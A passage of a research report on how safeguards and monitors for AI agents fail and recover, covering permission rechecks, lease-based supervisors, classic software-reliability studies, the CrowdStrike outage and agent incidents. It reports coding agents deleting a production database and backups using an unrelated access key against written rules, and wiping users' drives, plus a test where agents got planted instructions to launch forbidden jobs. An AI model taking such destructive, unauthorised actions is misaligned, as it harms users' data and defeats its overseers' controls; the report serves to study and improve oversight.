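Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when permission changes between planning and action. They scripted 112 cases in which, for example, the permission had expired or the service that confirms it had become unavailable. The original version of ARGUS refused none of these actions, while a version that rechecked the permission just before acting refused all 112. Any recovery that takes time needs this check, since an approval saved before a crash may no longer be valid afterwards.

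Five of the seven models in the first experiment belong to series released in 2024 or 2025, and newer models may drop safeguards less often. The researchers also triggered every fault themselves, so they measured how agents respond to a broken safeguard but not how often an agent's own work breaks one.

### Violations that no check detects

ARGUS can enforce a requirement only if it can tell whether the requirement has been met. *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the study of a robot control layer that fails closed by default, gives an example of poor detection. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, but a separate watcher that looked for violations while the robot was moving missed 38.7% of them.

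The 38.7% miss rate comes mostly from the researchers' own settings, so it isn't an estimate of how often a real detector would fail. They gave the watcher a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of noticing a violation, depending on the environment. Those chances average 60%, and the watcher caught 61.3% of violations. When the researchers varied the chance from zero to 100%, the detection rate rose from zero to 96.4%.

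Failing closed and restarting don't help with these misses, because the watcher is running normally when it overlooks a violation. In principle, repeated checks do. If each look at a continuing violation has an independent chance s of detecting it, then after k looks

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If looks were independent, with s = 0.6, two would catch 84% and three about 94%. The simulated watcher did only 1.3 percentage points better than expected from a single look, so repetition added little. A real monitor that misinterprets a command will probably misinterpret it again, so assuming independence is optimistic.

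Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested a similar limit with constructed cases in which a coding agent wants to write to a file. His gate allows the action only if every mandatory check passes, and it treats an unknown result as a failure. He compared it with a common alternative that adds up warning signals and allows the action if

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … < τ

where each m is 1 if that warning is present and 0 if not, each w is the warning's weight, and τ is the threshold for blocking. Suppose three warnings have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. Then no single warning can block an action, however serious it is. With weights and a threshold taken from a published example, the sum allowed 56 of 63 actions that should have been blocked. Zabolotnii proved that the two methods always agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided that each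 warning sometimes occurs alone.

The stricter gate did much worse on cases that its designer had not written. A model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gate's rules, and the gate allowed 35 of the 79 (44%) that contained a planted fault. No check existed for the faults in those 35 cases, so no check result was missing or unknown. Because the cases are artificial, the 44% does not predict the rate in a real deployment. Still, an operator who tests a gate only on failures its designers thought of will get a much lower rate.

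### Pausing agents when their supervisors fail

The experiments so far concern agents that crash and checks that fail. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) also tests what agents do when the infrastructure that supervises them goes down. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the runtime. It is designed for large computing clusters, where one command can start a simulation on thousands of machines.

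The system has three layers. A gate uses fixed rules, not a language model, to check each command that would start a job, and refuses any command it can't fully interpret. A supervisor wraps every process of a running job. Several coordinators jointly grant each process a short lease and renew it in response to heartbeats signed with a key, which is normally held in a hardware device. The supervisor pauses the process if its lease runs out and kills it if the device reports tampering.

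Metere assigned 16 agents, all using a small model with 8 billion parameters, to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid. Four of them also received planted instructions to start an oversized job and to archive the user's home directory. Over five runs, the agents attempted 24 of these forbidden launches. The gate denied all 24 and allowed all 108 other launches.

The score was perfect, but the policy was simple. Every permitted launch ran the same program as a single process, which made it easy to distinguish from a forbidden one. The gate also did not affect the quality of the work. In the best of three runs of the basic test, only 5 of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the correct value, and every wrong answer came from a permitted launch.

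### A measured exposure window

In two tests, Metere killed two of the four coordinators while jobs were running. The remaining two could not grant leases, because granting a lease takes three coordinators.

| Job | Lease | Time until all processes paused | Time to resume after the coordinators restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation with 16 processes | 6 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
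| 16 agents and their simulations | 10 seconds | 7.8–7.9 seconds | 2.0–2.1 seconds |

The pauses began before the full lease had passed because a lease runs from when the process sent its heartbeat, and the process gives it up slightly early for safety. During these measured exposure windows, which are of the kind calculated earlier for leases, the agents worked for almost eight seconds under permissions that the coordinators could no longer withdraw. At two actions a second, that is about 16 actions each.

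The agents kept their memory while paused, and all 16 later finished on their own. Pausing therefore makes failing closed less disruptive than ending the session does, at least when outages are short. But pausing stops only the agent's own processes. One request that an agent had sent to the language model before the pause still completed, and a payment request already on its way to a bank presumably would too.

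In another test, Metere deleted a file that stood in for one agent's hardware device. The agent's simulation was gone 58 milliseconds later. The supervisor killed only that agent, and the other 15 finished normally. This tests the response to a tampering report, not whether the device would notice real tampering. The supervisor also runs under the same user account as the job, so that account can interfere with it. Metere notes that a site can give the supervisor its own account, though this requires privileges that the default setup avoids.

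At first, the supervisor did not always stop everything an agent had launched. In one early version, its signals reached the agent but not the agent's simulation. In another, 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors had died. The supervisor now finds and stops every process descended from the agent before it kills any of them. Ordinary agents need the same precaution because they can start background scripts like those in *Agents of Chaos*.

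### Outages that the agents caused

Researchers deliberately caused most of the failures in these experiments. They stopped a slow agent, made a safeguard return errors or killed a coordinator at a time they chose. In Metere's tests, however, the agents twice disrupted their own control infrastructure just by running.

In the first attempt, 16 agents started at once and each tried to take control of the machine's one hardware device. Their requests collided, the device's answers got lost, and all 16 agents halted. Metere then gave the device a single owner that handles requests one at a time.

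The second disruption occurred when about 28 agent and simulation processes needed new leases at the same moment. The device could make about 20 signatures a second, so signing for all of them would have taken about 1.4 seconds, but the system dropped any request that had waited for one second. Eight processes lost their leases and paused for about a second.

Both times, the agents' ordinary activity overloaded a component that their supervision depended on, and the agents stopped. If the system had failed open, the same load would have left agents running without valid leases at the busiest moment. Metere expects that adding devices on a real cluster will solve the capacity problem, but he has not yet shown this because all his tests ran on one machine.

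Two accidents on one machine can't show how often agents bring down their own monitors, or what share of harmful actions would arrive during an outage the agent caused. Researchers could estimate that share by running the test actions described earlier while agents do demanding work on the monitor's host, without introducing artificial faults.

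## What bug reports and failure records show

Metere's tests on one machine produced two accidental disruptions, and failure records cover many more. Most of these records concern ordinary servers, but they are the best evidence on how often a crashed program works again after a restart.

### Gray's one fault in 132

The belief that it usually does comes largely from Gray (1985), *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, whose systems ran programs as process pairs, with a backup process that took over when the primary failed. He conjectured that most faults in production software are transient. He argued that reviews, testing and months or years of use remove the faults that occur every time and leave rare ones, such as timing clashes.

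Gray's one experiment used error logs from several dozen systems' spoolers, the programs that queue jobs for printers. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as deterministic if the partner failed too, which happened with only 1 of 132 faults.

The result is striking, but it comes from a single program, and Gray himself wanted better figures. He also analysed 166 failures of whole systems, which customers had reported over seven months from more than 2,000 installations. About a third involved new products that still had recurring bugs. After setting those and some disk failures aside, he had 107 left:

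| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Administration: maintenance, operation, configuration | 42% |
| Software | 25% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Environment, such as power and communications | 14% |

Process pairs did not mask these failures. A backup process can't correct a wrong setting or reconnect a module that a technician has unplugged. Gray advised customers who needed high availability to avoid immature products. That advice is hard to follow with agents, because most of the software that controls them is new and changes often.

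### Counting bugs instead of failures

In 2000, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan tested Gray's conjecture on the open-source Apache web server, GNOME desktop and MySQL database. They collected reports of serious bugs in released versions and removed duplicates, which reduced 5,220 reports on Apache to 50 distinct bugs. For each bug, they judged whether a retry would have worked from the instructions for reproducing it, the developers' comments and the source code. They sorted the bugs into three classes: deterministic bugs, such as Apache's crash on very long web addresses; transient bugs; and bugs with a lasting trigger, which depend on a condition outside the program that a restart probably won't change, such as a full disk.

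| Program | Deterministic | Lasting trigger | Transient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 36 (72%) | 7 (14%) | 7 (14%) | 50 |
| GNOME | 39 (87%) | 3 (7%) | 3 (7%) | 45 |
| MySQL | 38 (86%) | 4 (9%) | 2 (5%) | 44 |
| All three | 113 (81%) | 14 (10%) | 12 (9%) | 139 |

By this count, a retry would cure about one bug in eleven.

The bugs with lasting triggers look a lot like the ways an agent can disrupt a monitor on the same host. Apache failed when the disk was full, when its log reached the maximum file size and when it ran out of file descriptors, the handles a program needs for open files. MySQL failed when a web server on the same machine had used up the descriptors.

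One of Apache's transient bugs would not be transient for a monitor. Apache's own leftover processes could fill the process table, and the researchers classed this bug as transient because a recovery system would kill those processes. If an agent's processes fill the table, restarting the monitor doesn't remove them.

### Why the two counts differ

Gray counted failures as they happened, while the Michigan researchers counted distinct bugs. A timing bug that causes 100 failures would add 100 to Gray's kind of count but only one to theirs. The bug may be missing from the Michigan count if users don't report failures they can't reproduce, a bias the researchers acknowledge. A count of failures is more useful to a monitor's operator, as long as the monitor will receive the same mix of inputs in future.

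Testing may explain part of the gap. The Michigan researchers thought Tandem's software had probably been tested more, which would have removed mainly deterministic bugs. Open-source developers added features quickly, and the share of deterministic bugs stayed about the same across releases of Apache and MySQL. Control infrastructure for agents is probably closer to Apache in 2000 than to Tandem's spooler.

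Recovery also means different things in these studies. Gray's conjecture is that an operation will usually succeed if the program's state is reset before the retry. The Michigan researchers assumed a general-purpose recovery system that restores the program's entire state, because it has no information about which parts matter. Under that assumption, a restart can't cure a memory leak, so they classed a leak that took Apache past 100 MB in under five hours as deterministic. A restart with empty memory would probably have given Apache several more hours. A crash-only monitor discards its memory, so it should recover more often than their figure of 5–14%. In the microreboot experiments, restarts that discarded state cured most of the injected faults.

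More data from Tandem show how much the definition matters. *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995) used field records to evaluate process pairs in Tandem's operating system. In a 1993 paper, Lee and Iyer had reported that process pairs recovered from 82% of software faults. The Michigan researchers found that in some of these recoveries, the backup had started from a different state. In others, the fault affected only the backup, or the backup never repeated the task that had crashed the primary. Without these cases, only 29% of the faults were transient.

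Many services can recover well from a crash by skipping the task that caused it. For a monitor, that task is the review of a command, so skipping it counts as recovery only if the gate then refuses the command.

### A monitor that fails on the same command

Agents often retry a command after an error, so a deterministic bug in the monitor can recur all day without anyone intending it. Suppose a monitor crashes on every command longer than 30,000 characters, and one command in 10,000 is that long. With two commands a second and six seconds per outage, as in the earlier example, the monitor crashes about 17 times a day and is available 99.88% of the time. But if the gate fails open, every long command goes through unreviewed, and a faster restart improves the availability figure without changing that. The crashes come about 83 minutes apart on average, too rarely to exceed a typical limit on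 restart intensity.

Most of the inputs that crashed Apache and MySQL were ordinary. Besides the long addresses, they included an empty directory, an empty table and a query that matched no records. Agents routinely produce empty files and enormous outputs, so a team should test its monitor on such inputs before relying on it. The Michigan researchers also recommended programming languages that manage memory automatically, which rule out some of these bugs.

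The gate should refuse a command that keeps crashing the monitor and save a copy of it. A deterministic fault recurs on the same input, so a developer can use the copy to reproduce the crash. Retrying may work more often for monitors based on language models than it did for Apache, because the model's answer can vary. That variation doesn't help if the crash comes from the code that reads the command before the model sees it.

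### Bugs in the recovery code

Restarting can also fail because the recovery code itself has bugs. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, examined 103 such bugs in ZooKeeper, Hadoop MapReduce, Cassandra and HBase. These four widely used systems spread data or computation over many machines and have elaborate recovery mechanisms.

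| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery restored the state incorrectly | 29 | A crashed task stayed on a list, so its replacement couldn't deliver the results |
| Recovery clashed with other work | 22 | Two recovery procedures handled the same crashed server |
| The system missed a crash or restart, or noticed it late | 18 | A manager waited for ever for an answer from a dead machine |
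| Backups were missing or badly managed | 17 | A change took effect in memory but never reached the log |
| Recovery misjudged the state | 17 | A restarted machine counted old votes and made itself the leader |

Eleven of the bugs took down the whole system and 28 made individual machines unavailable. Another 22 lost data or left it inconsistent or out of date. Gao and colleagues took these cases from a wider database, in which bugs caused downtime about half as often.

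Two of the bugs arose because a machine restarted too quickly. The other machines detected crashes by timeout, and the machine was back before the timeout expired, so they carried on although it had lost its data. A monitor that restarts in two seconds behind a gate with a ten-second timeout could have the same problem. If it had been adding up an agent's small transfers, it would start again from zero without the gate detecting the restart. Each verdict should therefore carry a number that changes at every restart, so that the gate can detect the change and have the monitor reread the log before continuing.

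In 15 cases, something crashed while the system was recovering from an earlier crash. One HBase server locked a crashed server's data to take it over, then crashed too, and the data stayed locked permanently. A lease on the lock would have prevented this.

Candea and Fox expected recovery code to become reliable because it runs at every start. The study only partly supports this. A crash at a quiet moment was enough to trigger 32 of the 103 bugs. The other 71 needed a crash while a machine was in a particular internal state, which routine restarts would seldom produce. But the tests can be small. Four machines or fewer were enough to trigger 97% of the bugs, and three crashes with one reboot were enough for 87%. A team could deliberately crash its monitor at each step of handling a request, for example just before and just after it records a verdict.

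Fixing these bugs was difficult too. Twelve of the fixes were incomplete: two overlooked some cases, four introduced new bugs, and six only made the failure less likely. Gao and colleagues left out bugs without a clear description or fix and didn't count successful recoveries, so their study shows how recovery goes wrong but not how often.

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems. According to a 2015 article with the same title, 92% of the catastrophic failures came from incorrect handling of nonfatal errors. Some error handlers were empty, and others contained only a note to finish them later. The commit guard that treated a missing list as an empty one had a fault of this kind. A simple program that searches code for bad error handlers found 143 new bugs and bad practices. This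 is one of the easier checks a team can run on its gate.

### When retries keep an outage going

Sometimes a system stays down even though every component recovers as designed. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes outages that continue after the original cause has gone because the system's own reactions sustain them. For example, a short surge in traffic slows a server. Its clients time out and resend their requests, which keeps the server overloaded after the surge has passed. Brooker (2021) reports that Bronson and colleagues regard this feedback loop as the root cause, since many different triggers can start it.

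For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, some of them only probable. They added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the public cases. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days. At Amazon Web Services, at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade were metastable failures.

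A monitor's exposure window can therefore last longer than the detection time plus the restart time. A restarted monitor may face the same backlog that overwhelmed it before, which can extend the window to hours.

Whether a server recovers from an overload can depend on the length of its queue. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The simulation raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it still had not recovered half an hour later.

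A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, but the client waits only five, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up and sent another. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before the client gives up. Likewise, a gate should queue only as many commands as the monitor can review before their deadlines and refuse the rest immediately.

Huang and colleagues also derived a level of normal load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone:

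safe load = C / (w_L × w_C)

C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. A monitor that can review 30 commands a second and doesn't slow down under load has C = 30 and w_C = 1. If the gate retries each review up to twice, w_L is 3 and the safe load is 10 commands a second. If the agent also resubmits each failed command up to twice, w_L is 9 and the safe load is 3.3. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. A system above the safe load could get stuck, but it won't necessarily, as the simulation with the short queue shows.

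Operators ended more than half of these outages by shedding load, which means refusing some work. In an agent deployment, the way to shed load is to pause agents. Skipping reviews would reduce the monitor's load just as well, but it would leave the agents unsupervised.

### When restarts keep an outage going

A recovery manager can sustain an outage too. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, analysed an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. If one stopped sending heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. The incident went like this:

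1. Several servers crashed, and the rest became overloaded.
2. The manager began to wake replacements, which took time.
3. Meanwhile the overloaded servers were too busy to send heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well.
4. The replacements woke up to find few other servers active, became overloaded in turn and missed their own heartbeats.

The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered. Following Fox's advice to immediately turn a slowdown into a crash would have had the same effect here.

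Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until replacements are running. The delay must exceed the time a server takes to wake plus the heartbeat timeout. They proved that the system then recovers from any temporary wave of crashes, assuming, among other things, that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active.

Monitors could fall into the same cycle. Suppose five monitors can each review ten commands a second, and the agents send 42 a second. If one monitor crashes, the other four have to handle 10.5 each, so they fall behind and miss heartbeats. If a recovery manager kills them immediately, no monitor is running while the replacements load. If loading takes 60 seconds and the heartbeat timeout is ten seconds, the manager should wait more than 70 seconds before it stops a slow monitor. But it should immediately stop a monitor that approves a test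 action it should have blocked, as Sousa and colleagues' replicated service did when it had proof of a fault.

Short leases can also contribute to overload. After a power loss in 2014, Amazon's SimpleDB database was overloaded and down for more than four hours. Its servers could stay active only briefly without a heartbeat, and according to Huang and colleagues, this short timeout helped to start and sustain the overload. A longer timeout would have required fewer heartbeats and allowed more time for each. An operator who shortens an agent's lease to reduce its unmonitored time should check that the lease service can still renew every lease when all the agents request renewal at once after an outage.

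### Reports from 50 agent systems

The broadest collection of failure records for AI agents themselves is *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, November 2026). This review searched for public evidence of eight recovery mechanisms in 26 coding harnesses, 12 other programs that run agents for long periods, and 12 research prototypes. The eight include some that this report counts as prevention, such as human approval and sandboxes. Hapuarachchi recorded the strongest evidence for each mechanism in each system, and the top grade was a report from someone who had used the mechanism in a real run.

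He found 128 such reports, none of them about the research prototypes. Nineteen described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. The outcome of the other ten was unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Trace logs | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks together | 39 | 3 |
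| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | – |

These figures are not failure rates. In 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was a GitHub issue, and people rarely open an issue to say that a session resumed normally. If users of one harness resumed a million sessions and 99.99% of them worked, there would still be 100 failures to report. The review also counts each mechanism once per system, however many people use it. Hapuarachchi makes the same point about GitHub and treats the results as a record of incidents.

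AI models did most of the labeling. Two of them graded the evidence separately and agreed in 298 of 400 cases. AI agents then settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi alone checked every final label against its source.

The incidents are still useful as a list of what to test. Some sessions would resume only after the user deleted old locks by hand. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of leftover in distributed systems. Other sessions resumed without their settings. If those settings include the agent's permissions or its connection to a monitor, the agent could resume with less oversight than before. In Aider, undo also discarded a user's uncommitted work, and in Kilo Code, it reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

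None of the 25 reports on trace logs described an outright failure. People used the surviving logs to work out what had happened and repair it. The comparison with checkpoints makes logs look somewhat better than they are, because a log only has to be readable, while a checkpoint has to restore a working session. Reports of logs being used might also leave out logs that were lost in the crash. Even so, the reports are consistent with the case for protecting the log first.

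Approval led to full recovery in seven cases and failed in nine. Some people interrupted an agent in time to stop a runaway loop. But a Gemini CLI user chose to always allow a stuck installation command, and the agent went on to delete files in the user's home folders. The approval gate was working, but the user's standing approval was far too broad.

No harness could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems, for example by cancelling an order the agent had placed. Two of the long-running systems could clean up after a failed step, but only in their own records. Three research prototypes had tested compensation on benchmarks, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in practice. Users of current harnesses therefore have to prevent harmful outside actions or reverse them by hand.

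## Incidents in deployed systems

Few bug reports cover the whole course of a failure, but some incidents are documented well enough to follow from the first fault to the repair. One of these is among the most quoted success stories in software reliability.

### The telephone switch with nine nines

Ericsson's AXD301 was a switch for telephone and data networks whose control software contained about 2.1 million lines of Erlang. Erlang's supporters often cite the switch's availability as 99.9999999%, or "nine nines", which would allow about 32 milliseconds of downtime a year.

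When Armstrong looked for evidence for his thesis, he found only a PowerPoint presentation. It reported 99.9999999% reliability for a major customer's 11-node system but didn't explain how the figure was calculated. Engineers assured him that restarts and upgrades worked, but nobody could show him a record because the switch didn't log them.

An Ericsson engineer later explained the number in a mailing-list message, *clueless performance question* (Wiger, 2008). Armstrong wanted an officially approved figure for a talk at MIT, and the only one available was a quote from British Telecom about the initial trial of one network. The figure reflected a single failure, in which so many people called the television show *Pop Idol* that a control processor overloaded and rebooted, needlessly in Wiger's view. A standby processor took over, and the affected lines let no calls through for 15 seconds.

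Edwin Fine, who had heard Ericsson's Mats Cronqvist speak about the trial, recalled in an answer to Ning's Stack Overflow question *Erlang's 99.9999999% (nine nines) reliability* (2011) that it covered about five node-years, the combined running time of all the nodes. If a whole node had stopped for 15 seconds in that time, availability would have been about 99.99999%, or seven nines. It reaches nine nines only if the outage counts as a loss of about 1% of one node. That is possible, since only some lines went down, but the calculation relies on a second-hand account.

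Wiger adds that telecoms companies usually don't count disturbances shorter than 30 seconds, so the official figure for the same trial would now be 100%. Under that rule, a monitor could fail for 29 seconds ten times a day and still score 100%. If the monitor controls a gate that fails open, an agent taking two actions a second would get 580 unchecked actions through each day.

The switch's record in ordinary service is better evidence. Cronqvist reported in *Troubleshooting a Large Erlang System* (2004) that more than 1,000 of the switches were in service and that they were required to have less than five minutes of downtime a year. According to Wiger, field measurements over several years showed that the switches beat that target, though Ericsson didn't publish by how much.

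Recovery worked partly because the designers chose carefully what to save. Armstrong describes pairs of machines that backed each other up. Once a call was connected, the switch reduced it to a record of about one kilobyte and copied that record to the backup machine. A call still being set up had no backup copy, so a crash lost it and the caller's equipment tried again. Setup took only milliseconds, so few calls were at risk.

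The switch also failed closed without a separate gate, because new calls couldn't connect while the switch's controller was down. An agent with its own credentials can keep acting when its monitor is down, unless someone builds it to depend on the monitor.

Restarts couldn't fix most of the remaining problems. Support staff told Cronqvist that the most common causes in the field were handling errors, such as applying the wrong upgrade, followed by hardware faults and C code from outside suppliers. *Language Bindings for Erlang Again (Opinion)* (Wiger, 2006) likewise names maintenance and upgrades as the biggest sources of telecoms downtime. Reducing these problems requires prevention, such as testing an upgrade first and keeping a way to reverse it. In the *Pop Idol* overload, refusing some calls earlier might have avoided the reboot.

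### A monitor that crashed its own host

The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, which monitors ordinary computers for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, which lets it start before most other software and inspect activity across the machine. However, an error there can crash the whole operating system.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 through these steps:

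1. In February, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Tests missed the mismatch because every rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read a value for it.
3. On 19 July, the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and passed it.
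4. The sensor tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, put the damage at billions of dollars.

The fault was deterministic, and its trigger was stored on disk. The sensor's kernel driver loads early during start-up, so a restarted machine read the same rule and could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with bringing many systems back within hours. Ten days after the update, the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had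 been the week before the update, and a variation of about 1% is normal.

A monitor for agents could fail in the same way after a policy update. One remedy is to keep the last policy that worked and revert to it if the monitor crashes soon after loading a new one. The program that decides whether to revert has to survive the crash.

CrowdStrike's remedies were mostly preventive. The company now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Either check would have stopped this crash. CrowdStrike also sends new rules to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if no problems appear. If the first group had been 1% of the eight million machines, about 80,000 would have crashed.

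Before the outage, CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor extensively, but it treated rules as configuration data and sent them out without a staged rollout. The rules were meant to let the sensor respond to new attacks quickly, without a software release. An operator who tightens an agent's policy during an emergency faces the same trade-off between speed and testing. Even a few minutes on a test machine would catch a policy that crashes every monitor that loads it.

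### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft responded with the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which combines prevention and recovery. Its current description and earlier announcement include these changes:

| Change | What it does | Likely effect in an outage like CrowdStrike's |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual updates, required of partner security vendors | Sends an update to small groups of machines first | Fewer machines crash |
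| Quick Machine Recovery | Detects widespread start-up failures and downloads a fix from Windows Update | Machines recover without a technician's visit |
| Point-in-time restore | Returns a PC to an earlier snapshot of its system, programs and files | A machine can go back to the state before the update |
| Windows Endpoint Security Platform | Lets security products run outside the kernel | The product may crash, but Windows keeps running |

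Quick Machine Recovery repairs a machine from outside its broken operating system, just as crash-only design recommends putting a component's power switch outside the component. It is off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows, so an administrator has to turn it on before an outage. Point-in-time restore keeps its snapshots on the PC, so any agent with full access to the machine can reach them.

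Moving security products out of the kernel will take longer. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that significant work remained before a robust product could run without any kernel driver. Microsoft planned a private preview of the new platform for security vendors in summer 2025, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates*. In Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), CrowdStrike praised the plans and said it had met the programme's new standards.

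Moving the sensor out of the kernel also changes what happens when it fails. The machines that crashed in July 2024 were unusable, but no programs were running on them unmonitored. If a sensor crashes outside the kernel, other programs keep running unmonitored until it is back. Most businesses will gladly accept that, but a machine that runs an AI agent then also needs a gate that blocks the agent when the sensor stops.

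### A database and its backups on one volume

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the cloud provider that held the data, confirmed the central event. Its account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), describes an authenticated request to delete a storage volume.

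Many of the other details rest on posts by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, as summarised by the Australian technology magazine Information Age. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and, on its own initiative, deleted a volume to try to fix the problem, using an access key unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

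PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had acted, it listed the rules it had broken. This answer, which commentators called a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model generates such an answer after the event from the text of the conversation.

The agent, the key and Railway's interface all worked in this incident, so a supervisor would have had nothing to restart. Recovery depended entirely on the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume as the database. Crane says he didn't know this, although it was in Railway's documentation.

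The chance of losing everything is

P(database lost) × P(backup lost, given that the database is lost)

Suppose the database has a 2% chance of being deleted each year. If a separate backup turns out to be unusable 5% of the time, the chance of losing both is 0.1% a year. If the backup is on the same volume and the whole volume is deleted, the backup is always lost too, so the chance stays at 2%. The same applies to backups on another machine if the agent holds a key that can delete them.

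The most recent backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Its staff rebuilt bookings from payment receipts and emails, which had survived because they were outside the deleted volume. Crane later reported that Railway had recovered the newer data. Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*, a news summary, attributes the recovery to Railway's off-site disaster backups, which the agent's request had not touched.

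News reports often give the length of the outage as 30 hours, as does the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Crane wrote in his original post, of which Readwise has a copy, that more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. The figure is therefore a minimum for how long the newer data were missing, and it doesn't measure how long customers were without the service.

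A key that worked only in the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume, and a delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway already had a 48-hour grace period for deleted resources, which Abdelwahab had described in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, but the agent's request took a route without that protection. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions through its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

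Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes. The deletion took only nine seconds, so the alert came too late to stop it, but a 48-hour delay before deletion would have left almost two days to cancel it.

### Agents that deleted their own harness

The damage at PocketOS was on another company's servers, but other agents have damaged the machine running their own harness. In June 2025, a Cursor user described such a case in *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*. In "YOLO mode", Cursor ran commands without asking first. While the user was moving a project from one web framework to another, the agent tried to delete some old files, failed, and then deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor.

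A file-recovery program didn't help much, but the user got everything back within hours from copies on Google Drive and GitHub. Restarting Cursor would have been impossible because the program was gone, and a supervisor on the same disk would presumably have been lost too.

Miguel_Costa reported much the same thing in *Cursor wiped out my entire laptop*. Cursor's restore checkpoint did nothing, and on the second day he was still trying to recover his files. He couldn't look up the program's version for the bug report form because Cursor had deleted itself. Neither user had logs, so the two accounts don't establish which command did the damage.

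A later case has better evidence because part of the agent's record survived. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, a user had asked only for a copy of a code repository. A Cursor employee examined a screenshot of the agent's reasoning and commands. The agent had suspected that a build folder still contained old files and generated a command to clear it. Two Windows command programs handled the command's quotation marks differently, which shortened the path, so the command deleted far more than the folder. The user estimated that the deletion took two to three seconds.

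Cursor had no sandbox for such commands on Windows, and the user had turned off confirmation and kept no backups. The employee recommended confirmation or a list of permitted commands, but conceded that confirmation doesn't eliminate the risk. A person may approve a command that looks harmless but expands into something else when it runs. A virtual machine without the user's files would have limited the loss even if nobody noticed the mistake.

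An agent can also disable its harness without deleting it. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* describes a December 2025 case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a Mac user's home directory. The directory included the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords and keys, and Claude Code could then no longer connect to its own service. A monitor that kept its credentials there would also have lost its connection.

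In all these cases, the harmful action also damaged the machine that a local monitor would have needed. Such actions count toward c, the share of harmful actions that cause their own outage, in the earlier formula for correlated outages. A copy of the log on another machine would at least have recorded the command, and a gate outside the host could have protected remote data after the local controls were gone.

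Adversa AI sells a control layer for agents, so it has an interest in presenting these incidents as a reason to buy one. Its own product fails open, so a crash never blocks a developer.

### Possible, but how often?

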